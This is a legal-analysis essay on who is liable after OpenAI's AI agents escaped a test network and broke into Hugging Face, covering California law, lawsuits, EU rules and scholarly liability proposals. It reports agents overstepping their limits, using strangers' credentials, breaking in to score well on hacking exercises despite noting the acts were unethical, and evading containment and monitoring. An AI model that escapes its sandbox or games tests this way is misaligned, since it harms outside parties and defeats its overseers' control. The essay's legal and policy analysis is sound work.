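OpenAI's first account of the incident focused on what its models had done. An article in Lawfare observed that the failure OpenAI described was neither negligence nor a badly configured test environment. In California, a company can no longer use that kind of account as a legal defense. Since January 1, 2026, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, passed as Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* has the full text.

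Defendants have long been able to blame an independent person whose actions came between their carelessness and the harm. If a builder leaves a ladder against a house and a burglar climbs it, the builder can argue that the burglar's own decision caused the theft. Section 1714.46 stops OpenAI from making the same argument about its agents.

No defendant had won with such an argument, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), which cites Air Canada's attempt to blame its chatbot as an example of someone trying. The trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They worried that courts would read it as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, including evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The law as enacted expressly preserves all three:

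| What OpenAI might argue | Does section 1714.46 allow it? |
|---|---|
| The agents acted by themselves, so OpenAI is not responsible | No |
| A careful company would not have foreseen an attack on an outside business | Yes |
| The agents would have broken in even if OpenAI had taken more care | Yes |
| Other people's carelessness contributed | Yes |
| Nobody at OpenAI knew about the access | Probably, where the claim requires knowledge |

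The first two arguments can rest on the same facts. OpenAI could still tell a jury that its agents found a flaw no human knew about, but only as evidence that careful people could not have expected an escape. The claimant would respond by pointing to the alerts.

Several other parties might share the fault. The software that the agents broke through had a flaw, Hugging Face's own systems had weaknesses, and some of its users had left login details exposed online. Suppose Hugging Face lost $10 million and a jury put 70% of the fault on OpenAI, 20% on the software's maker and 10% on Hugging Face. California generally lets a victim collect its whole financial loss, minus the share for its own fault, from any liable defendant. OpenAI could therefore owe Hugging Face $9 million and have to seek $2 million of it from the software's maker.

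The section does not help a claimant prove the rest of the case. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the committee that the bill did not limit the plaintiff's burden of proof in any way. If a claim requires carelessness or knowledge, the claimant must still prove that a person or company was careless or had the required knowledge.

### LASST's suit against OpenAI

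Hugging Face had the most straightforward claim but did not sue. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI to publish the agents' records and commit $100 million worth of computing power to cyber defense, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. In September, Nvidia announced it would buy Hugging Face.

On September 29 a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, thought it important that "somebody do it" (California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026)). Constantin's *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the suit appears to be the first public attempt to hold a developer liable for harm caused by an AI system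 that escaped its control.

LASST relies on California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a computer system or causes someone else to. The act lets the owner of the computers sue, but LASST does not own them, so it sued under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties challenge business practices that break other laws.

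The most difficult part of LASST's claim is the word "knowingly". Just Security explains that under American criminal law, a person generally acts knowingly if they know the facts that make their conduct a crime, even if they don't know it is illegal. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges both that the agents accessed Hugging Face "knowingly" and that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or willful blindness.

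The allegation about the agents has some support. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that METR found some agents had written in their reasoning that what they were doing was "out of scope and unethical". But LASST would need a court to treat an agent's reasoning as the company's knowledge, and no established rule does that. Section 1714.46 doesn't either, because it removes a defense without attributing anything to the developer.

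The allegation about employees depends on which facts they knew. According to OpenAI, nobody there knew that agents were inside Hugging Face's systems until the intrusion was over. A person is willfully blind if they strongly suspect a fact and deliberately avoid confirming it. The June 27 decision to let the test continue comes closest to that, but the responders had investigated, and they shut the service down on July 5, so the decision looks more like poor judgment than deliberate avoidance.

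LASST might have a stronger case based on events in May. Agents in other training runs were already using Hugging Face credentials that belonged to strangers, and around the same time an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission. OpenAI has not said publicly whether that team saw where the agents went. If it did, LASST could argue that OpenAI kept running agents it knew were entering other people's accounts. According to *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026), LASST told the court that OpenAI knew its agents were running amok, but that would not show OpenAI knew they were entering someone else's system.

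LASST also has to show that it suffered a loss of its own. It does not believe that any AI system has hacked it, so it relies on the "dozens of hours" its staff diverted to briefing regulators, other groups and the public about the incident. *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) supports this argument. In that case, the California Supreme Court held that an organization can sue under the Unfair Competition Law if it spent resources responding to a practice that threatened its mission, as long as it was not simply preparing to sue. OpenAI can answer that explaining the dangers of new technology is LASST's normal work, so the incident changed the subject of that work without causing a loss.

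LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" any computer without authorization, whether directly or through its agents. It is not seeking damages, which private plaintiffs can't get under the Unfair Competition Law. An order in those words would have the same weakness as the claim, because if nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing in July, the same events could happen again without breaching it. LASST also wants a ban on unfair business practices that threaten serious harm to the public. That could cover careless testing, but a judge would have to decide which kinds of testing it forbids.

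To get an order, LASST must also persuade the court that the harm is likely to recur. LASST lists other systems that OpenAI's agents entered, including Australian government websites. OpenAI can point to its new controls and its pause in training its most capable models. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, called the Hugging Face intrusion "a serious incident" but the lawsuit "completely without merit". The court does not appear to have made any important rulings yet.

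### Why a criminal case would be harder

Prosecutors could not use section 1714.46, because it covers harm to a "plaintiff". They would also have to prove somebody's state of mind beyond reasonable doubt. The basic offense in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the law that Amazon invoked against Perplexity, requires intentional access. A separate offense covers knowingly sending code and intentionally causing damage by doing so.

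Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, suggest that a third offense might apply, which covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company could be reckless if it set a highly capable model to exploit software flaws, switched off its safeguards and left it some connection to the outside world. But recklessness in this offense relates only to the damage, so prosecutors would still have to prove that someone intended the access, and OpenAI's staff were trying, however inadequately, to keep the agents in.

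The two cases that Cohen and colleagues cite don't remove this difficulty, because both defendants meant their code to reach other people's machines, whereas nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program in 1988 that spread across university, government and military computers and caused far more damage than he expected. He had written it to enter other people's computers. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit upheld his conviction because the law required him to intend only the access, not the damage. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), Porsche had deliberately sent customers' cars an update that damaged equipment in them.

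Calo doubts that a criminal case would succeed. Calo said a company or individual would have to be "at least reckless", which Calo described as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and building or prompting the system anyway. That is stricter than the usual meaning of recklessness and close to the near certainty that usually counts as intent. OpenAI's staff may have taken a serious risk on July 7, but nothing in the published timeline suggests that they were nearly certain a crime would occur.

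Prosecutors might try to treat the agents as instruments. Federal law punishes a person who "willfully causes" an act that would be a crime if that person had done it directly, so using an agent would be no defense for someone who deliberately sent it to break into a company. But willfulness normally means intending to do something the law forbids, which is even further from what OpenAI's staff seem to have intended.

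Federal law makes it easier to convict a company than Arizona's law did in the Uber case. A company can be guilty of a crime that any employee, not just a senior manager, commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. But some employee must have committed the crime, and at OpenAI the relevant information was spread among several people. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew. Courts have been more reluctant to combine employees' knowledge to prove intent, because several people can each know a harmless-looking fact without having formed a plan.

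Poor communication inside a company is therefore evidence of negligence, because a careful company would have put the May and June warnings together. But it also makes a crime harder to prove, because no single person may have known enough.

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told the attorney general to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to access computers illegally. An executive order can change which cases prosecutors pursue, but not what they have to prove. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record who approved each reduction in safeguards and why, since a documented risk analysis can rebut a charge of recklessness. The same record could help prosecutors if it showed that someone had accurately described the danger and gone ahead anyway.

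### What the state attorneys general have done

State attorneys general have mostly relied on civil laws that do not require proof that anyone intended a break-in. A coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and state officials asked the company to preserve its documents. On August 24, Alabama announced a subpoena (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The state is investigating whether OpenAI's safety controls and oversight broke its consumer protection laws, according to MLex's *OpenAI facing investigation by Alabama AG into AI-driven Hugging Face hack* (2026).

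California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September and, by the state's account, received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents. On November 16 he sued OpenAI in the same court as LASST. The state calls the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth first (Deccan Chronicle's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, according to Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026). OpenAI says the state is singling it out for a problem that every major lab faces.

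The state's first main claim is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading users and the public about its testing. The agents' autonomy has no bearing on this claim, because people at OpenAI made the statements. The second is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with something the whole community has a right to, such as clean water or an open road. OpenAI can object that an attack on one company is a private wrong. The state can respond by pointing to the other incidents, which include intrusions at dozens of organizations and access to employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

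Unlike LASST, an attorney general can sue under the Unfair Competition Law without having lost anything. The state can collect fines of $2,500 per violation, but the total depends on what counts as one violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents, the fines would come to $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted each of the roughly 17,000 actions that Hugging Face recorded during the intrusion, they would reach $42.5 million. If it counted each misled user and there were a million of them, the fines would reach $2.5 billion. The state also wants the court to order OpenAI to give up its gains and stop the harm.

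Several other suits against OpenAI overlap only partly with this one. Florida sued in June, before the intrusion, over ChatGPT's effects on children. In September it asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in November, according to the Hindustan Times article *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. The article also reports that nonprofit groups sued to stop five companies from developing more advanced models, under California's unfair competition law and for public nuisance. On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI over how it designed and marketed ChatGPT, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026).

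### The European Commission and the research exemption

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce this requirement since August 2, 2026. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission's questions to leading developers include whether they run models in environments the models can't escape.

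On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or possibly January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's yearly sales, and the Commission would not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in.

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover the incidents, because it exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. That argument is strongest for the model that did most of the hacking, an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. It is weaker for the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, if OpenAI was already offering it in Europe. The exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for tests that a company plans to run outside the laboratory, and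 OpenAI planned to keep its tests inside.

People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that view, selling powerful models gives a company a duty to assess risks, including those in how it handles the models before release. This interpretation suits the Act's purpose better, because a model that can break into another company is dangerous whether or not anyone can buy it. It fits the wording of the exemption less well, and a court may not accept that a general duty to assess risks overrides a specific exclusion for testing.

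The duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until three weeks after the intrusion. OpenAI could also argue, then, that a fine for what happened in July would be retroactive. The Commission might avoid that dispute by concentrating on whether OpenAI's precautions were still inadequate after August 2, 2026.

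## Proposals for harm that no person intended

OpenAI's staff had several warnings before its agents broke into Hugging Face, so a court can ask whether they responded carelessly. The philosopher Andreas Matthias worried about harms where a court would find no carelessness at all. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias, a former programmer, argued that such harms would become common:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be free to choose between different actions.
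2. Programmers used to write every instruction a machine followed. With neural networks and similar methods they train the machine instead, and cannot check everything it has learned.
3. A machine in a changing environment has to keep learning while people use it. It learns partly by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable.
4. People often cannot supervise such a machine, because it has information they lack, works too fast for them or would cost too much to watch.
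5. Society will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
6. Some harms will therefore occur for which it would be unjust to blame anyone.

Matthias gives the example of an office tower whose elevators learn from the traffic in the building. One day they leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted that wait, so Matthias thinks it would be unfair to blame the manufacturer.

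Matthias's argument depends on a strict standard of control. A manufacturer might know that 97% of its elevators run within 1% of their best performance, but Matthias dismisses such figures because they don't guarantee that a particular machine will work. Such figures matter in negligence law, because only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable.

### Is there a gap at all?

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* attributes the same view to another philosopher, Robert Sparrow, and illustrates it with a self-driving car that hits someone. Philosophers who think the gap is an illusion look for an earlier moment when someone had control. A driver who falls asleep cannot control the car when it crashes, but people blame the driver for setting off exhausted. They can likewise blame a developer for releasing an agent too soon.

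This works only if the earlier decision was wrong, because otherwise there is no fault to trace the harm back to. Matthias accepts that such accidents happened before machines could learn. If a Mars rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm, while its operator on Earth waits 20 minutes for each radio signal, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost. It is harder to accept that nobody is to blame for a break-in by an AI agent, because it looks like something a person did on purpose.

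Another proposal is for people to accept responsibility in advance. In 2015 the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed that someone of high standing could sign a "blank check" accepting responsibility for whatever a military robot does, in return for the prestige of the office. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act similarly requires a company to take responsibility for a self-driving car before the government authorizes it. Agreeing in advance is a good reason to make a company pay but a poor reason to imprison someone, because signing a form does not make a person guilty of an act they could not have prevented.

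By 2023 Matthias was more concerned with corporate power. According to The Irish Times (2023), Matthias thought that closing the gap meant tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

### Two developers and one break-in

Legal scholars have mostly asked who should pay, and their proposals are easiest to compare when applied to the same case. Suppose a developer tests an AI agent on hacking exercises. Without being asked to, the agent escapes from the test network and breaks into another company's servers to find the answers, causing $10 million of damage.

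In one version, a careful developer had isolated the network, monitored the agent and never seen an escape, but the agent used a flaw that nobody knew about. In the other, a careless developer had seen earlier escapes, did little about them and left the agent unmonitored.

Under existing negligence law, only the careless developer should have to pay. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that this developer should not escape liability just because the agent's route was novel or obscure. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable Through Existing Tort Doctrines*, also thinks that established rules, including those on foreseeability, still work for AI. But a claim under a hacking statute would probably fail against both developers, since no person intended the access.

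### Reasonable conduct instead of intent

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose removing that obstacle. Where a law requires a human to have acted with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, they would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the AI system acted reasonably. A developer would then be liable under the hacking statute too, but only if they had been careless.

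They argue that the law considers a person's state of mind partly to protect human liberty. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in online threat cases to show that the defendant had some understanding of the threatening nature of the words, because people might avoid lawful speech without that requirement. This reason does not apply to an AI program, which has no liberty to protect and cannot be frightened out of speaking.

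If unreasonable conduct were enough for a hacking conviction, an engineer who runs an AI system could go to prison for a badly configured test. Ayres and Balkin can reply that their two worked examples, defamation and copyright, are mainly about compensation, where a mistaken judgment costs a company money. Their argument is much more convincing if it is limited to such areas of law.

They also say that nobody should get a lower duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one, but their test seems to allow that. If a human employee had broken in to cheat on the exercises, even the careful developer would have to pay.

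### Five signs of intent

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, keep intent but change how courts find it. Courts already infer it from behavior and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay would do the same with an AI agent's conduct, using five factors, and hold the people or companies behind it responsible:

| Factor | The agent that broke in |
|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | High, because nobody told it to leave the test |
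| Persistence toward a goal | High, if it kept trying after its first routes failed |
| Inducing people to rely on it | Absent, because the victim never dealt with it |
| Opacity | Lower if the developer kept full records |
| Setting in which it operates | High risk, because the exercises involve hacking |

A court hearing a civil claim could conclude that the break-in was intentional and attribute it to the developer. In experiments, agents kept pursuing their goal in all fifty trials in which researchers put one obstacle after another in the way. Some switched programming languages to get around a problem. This suggests that developers should expect persistence, though it doesn't show that every agent will break the law to succeed.

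Most of the factors describe the agent, so the careful and careless developers would score almost the same. The factors have no fixed weights, so the outcome is hard to predict. Mondaq describes them as a framework for organizing arguments, not yet a recognized legal test. Gervais and Nay think it is an advantage that an agent's conduct can count as intentional for a civil claim but not for a crime.

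They spend more time on the objection that an agent with legally recognized intent is effectively a legal person. They answer that a finding of intent would apply to one type of claim at a time, leave a human or company responsible, and give the agent no rights.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a version that gives more weight to the care people took. They would use an agent's goals, predictions and safety features as evidence of what the people behind it intended, what they could foresee and what they did to prevent harm. Isolating the network would then count in the careful developer's favor.

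### The agent as an employee

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would extend to AI agents the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' misconduct at work. In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, he argues that if the law gave AI systems duties of care, a company would be liable for an agent's misconduct while the agent pursued an assigned task. Both developers would then be liable, because the agent broke into Hugging Face to score well on the test they had set.

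Weil compares an AI agent with a nightclub bouncer. The club is liable if the bouncer breaks a customer's arm while working the door, but not if the bouncer leaves the post to attack a romantic rival. On this reasoning, a developer would not be liable if its agent broke into a system to pursue a goal it had accidentally picked up in training. This is awkward because an agent with its own agenda may be more dangerous than one that cheats on a test. The comparison also fits poorly because the developer trained the agent, while the club had no part in the bouncer's romantic rivalry.

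In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) suggests using the record of an interaction to find where an agent left its assigned task. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. Such a large payment arguably fell outside the task. When an agent leaves its task, Yao would rely on strict product liability, among other rules. This would protect many users, but it would be hard to apply to the break-in, because a developer that is still testing an agent may not have sold any product.

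### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, prefers a rule that would apply whatever the agent was trying to do. People who blast with dynamite or keep tigers must pay for the harm they cause even if they took every reasonable precaution, and Weil argues that the development of frontier AI should be treated in much the same way. Under that rule, both developers would owe the full $10 million. Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, draws a similar conclusion from the Hugging Face intrusion, where the reported data loss was fairly harmless but could have been much worse.

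Courts would have to extend the existing rule. Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains that the rule covers uncommon activities that create a serious risk of "physical harm" even when people take reasonable care. Stolen files and cracked passwords are not physical harm, so the break-in itself might fall outside the rule unless a court or legislature changed it.

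A second difficulty is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose 99 of every 100 break-ins cost $10 million and the other causes a $100 billion disaster. A developer worth $20 billion would leave $80 billion of that disaster unpaid, so it would have too little reason to prevent it. Weil would correct this with punitive damages in smaller cases. Spreading the missing $80 billion over the 99 ordinary break-ins would add about $808 million to each, or about 81 times the actual damage. The US Supreme Court has indicated that few awards above nine times the actual damage will be constitutional. The calculation also depends on the chance of disaster, which nobody can reliably estimate.

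Weil has also proposed requiring companies to carry insurance as soon as they start using a model internally, according to *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*. Insurance would help pay for larger losses, and insurers would have a reason to demand precautions.

Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work?* warns that tort liability could bring the software industry's dynamism "to a dramatic halt". Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung object more narrowly that liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators act. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the core problem, that frontier developers create risks for other people. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), Weil proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems'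 conduct and for catastrophic risks.

### Following the human choices

Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, traces responsibility for an AI system's behavior to the choices that led to it. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes his framework, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. It has five layers: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the care people take afterward. At each layer, a court would ask who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm and how to divide responsibility.

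In the break-in, the developer made nearly every choice. It rewarded high scores, trained the agent, set up the network and wrote the instructions. The careless developer also failed in the last layer by not acting on earlier escapes. Other cases involve more parties, such as a company that removes another company's safeguards. Lior told Axios that frontier labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

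A list of choices doesn't decide a case, and Hilbert does not claim that it can produce exact percentages of fault. The proposal has more effect where it shifts the burden of proof. When foreseeable harm occurs, a court could presume that the company was at fault unless it showed adequate care. A developer could rebut the presumption with its monitoring records, but would have little evidence to offer if it had been careless.

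Hilbert also considers harm that several companies caused jointly. Under Superfund, the American law on cleaning up hazardous waste, one polluter may have to pay the whole bill when nobody can divide the harm among the polluters. A similar rule would spare victims from working out how much each company contributed, but a minor contributor could end up paying for everyone.

### Dogs, foxes and wolves

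Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard take their categories from medieval English law on animals. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* explains that they sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them:

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody can answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian, such as a city's advice chatbot | Fox, such as an open model that thousands of people have modified |
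| High risk | Pit bull, such as software that controls a car | Wolf, such as agents that earn money and create more agents |

Owners would remain liable for AI agents classed as "Pomeranians" or "pit bulls". Regulators would regulate pit bulls more closely and keep "wolves" away from anything dangerous. Weinstock also wants high-risk agents to carry digital "dog tags" that identify their owners.

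The magazine presents the Hugging Face intrusion as one version of the wolf scenario. After OpenAI came forward, the case fit the pit bull category better, because OpenAI built the agents, ran them and can pay. For the few days when nobody knew whose agents they were, Hugging Face faced something like a wolf. Dog tags identifying their owner would have shortened that period if the agents had kept them on during the break-in.

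In animal law, the keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for the harm it causes, but a dog's owner traditionally is only if the owner knew that the dog was dangerous. If courts treated agents like dogs, only the careless developer would be strictly liable, because of the earlier escapes. Gervais and Nay object that nobody designs an animal, whereas courts can trace an agent's conduct to its maker's choices. That is a good reason to hold developers to a stricter standard than dog owners.

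### Making the agent a legal person

In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might eventually become "electronic persons". The victim could then sue the agent itself. But an agent owns nothing, so the judgment would be worthless unless the law required the developer to fund it.

Mukherjee and Chang describe a system of this kind in Roman law. Slaves had no legal personality, but a master could give a slave a fund to do business with. Creditors could generally recover only up to the value of the fund, unless the slave had followed the master's orders. If the developer put $1 million into such a fund, the victim of the break-in would recover at most $1 million of its $10 million loss. A guaranteed fund would still help the careful developer's victim, who gets nothing under negligence law, but the careless developer's victim would lose $9 million if the fund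 replaced other claims.

Shruti Rajagopalan argues that personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient, according to Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). The law has long recognized nonhuman persons, including companies, Hindu idols and rivers, but each has acted through human officeholders whom courts can question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder.

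Criminal punishment is also a poor fit because a fine or a prison sentence would have little effect on software. Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch made the best case they could for punishing AI and concluded that it was not worth the large changes to the law. Matthias (2009) took personhood more seriously in *From coder to creator*, proposing five criteria for treating machines as responsible in a purely legal sense. Weinstock suggests that agents nobody can trace might be treated like corporations, with insurance pools or public funds to pay victims. The agent's legal status would add little, since the money would come from the pool or fund.

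### Punishing the risk

In *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, the developer and writer Laurie Voss imagines telling a bot to make as much money as possible, and the bot then robs a bank. Voss finds it absurd that there might be no crime because nobody mentioned robbery.

Gervais and Nay suggest new endangerment offenses that would punish people for knowingly exposing others to a serious and unjustified danger, regardless of what harm followed. The careless developer might be guilty because it knew about the earlier escapes, but the careful one would not be. Developers can object that tests exist to find danger, and Voss reports the argument that removing a car's brakes for a crash test does not make the crash a crime. But engineers run crash tests on closed tracks, and an endangerment offense could apply to a developer that failed to contain its tests after a system had already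 escaped.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) goes further and proposes strict liability offenses for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. It focuses on agents that hire people online to carry out parts of a crime without telling them its purpose. Strict criminal liability would cover those cases, but it would also convict developers who had been careful, which is harder to justify than making their company pay compensation. By October 2026, several US senators from both parties were calling for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced AI, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

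### When more oversight changes the result

The careful developer monitored its agent and the careless one did not, so comparing them shows where oversight affects who pays:

| Proposal for civil liability | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable conduct (Ayres and Balkin) | Does not pay | Pays |
| Five factors (Gervais and Nay) | Probably pays | Pays |
| The employee rule (Weil) | Pays | Pays |
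| Strict liability (Weil) | Pays | Pays |
| Presumed fault (Hilbert) | Does not pay if it proves its care | Pays |
| The traditional dog rule | Does not pay | Pays |
| Legal personhood | Pays what it put in the fund | Pays what it put in the fund |

A developer that has to pay in any case still has a reason to monitor, because monitoring can prevent the break-in. The rules differ in how much reason they give a company to monitor.

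A rule based on knowledge gives a company the least reason to monitor its AI system, because a company that does not monitor gathers no evidence against itself. The traditional rule on dog owners' liability has this weakness, and so does the Singapore court's focus on what a programmer knew. Ramakrishnan, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, also discusses how liability rules can create perverse incentives over evidence and transparency.

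Suppose a developer's agents have a 2% chance each year of causing a $10 million break-in, an expected loss of $200,000. Monitoring costs $60,000 a year and cuts the chance to 0.5%, an expected loss of $50,000. It prevents $150,000 of harm, so it is well worth its cost. Under the knowledge rule, suppose that monitoring staff always see a warning before the remaining break-ins. The developer's expected yearly costs are:

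| Rule | Without monitoring | With monitoring | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability only for known dangers | $0 | $110,000 | Don't monitor |
| Negligence, if victims can always prove the lack of monitoring | $200,000 | $60,000 | Monitor |
| Negligence, if victims can prove it a quarter of the time | $50,000 | $60,000 | Don't monitor |
| Strict liability | $200,000 | $110,000 | Monitor |

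Negligence works well only if victims can find out what the developer failed to do. Under strict liability, the developer pays whether or not anyone can prove a lapse, and its own records cannot increase its liability. But the careful developer's costs rise from $60,000 to $110,000, because it also pays for break-ins that reasonable care would not have prevented.

Hilbert's presumption would achieve much of the same effect at a lower cost to careful companies. A developer without records could not prove it had been careful and would usually have to pay. Gervais and Nay similarly suggest that courts draw conclusions against a defendant that controlled a system and cannot explain what it did. However, people harmed by a careful developer's system would still bear their own losses, and a company might keep impressive records of monitoring that rarely prevents harm.

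Strict liability could also discourage useful tests. Suppose the hacking exercises are worth $90,000 a year to the developer and $300,000 to the public, because they reveal dangerous abilities before release. Under negligence, the developer spends $60,000 on monitoring and runs the exercises. Under strict liability, the exercises would cost the developer $110,000, so it cancels them, although the public would have gained far more than the expected harm.

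Under strict liability, a developer that cancels its tests would know less about the agents it releases but would still have to pay for the harm they do. That gives it a reason to keep testing, as long as it expects victims to identify its agents and to have the money to pay those victims. If it doubts either, a legislature could pay for part of the testing or require testing before release.
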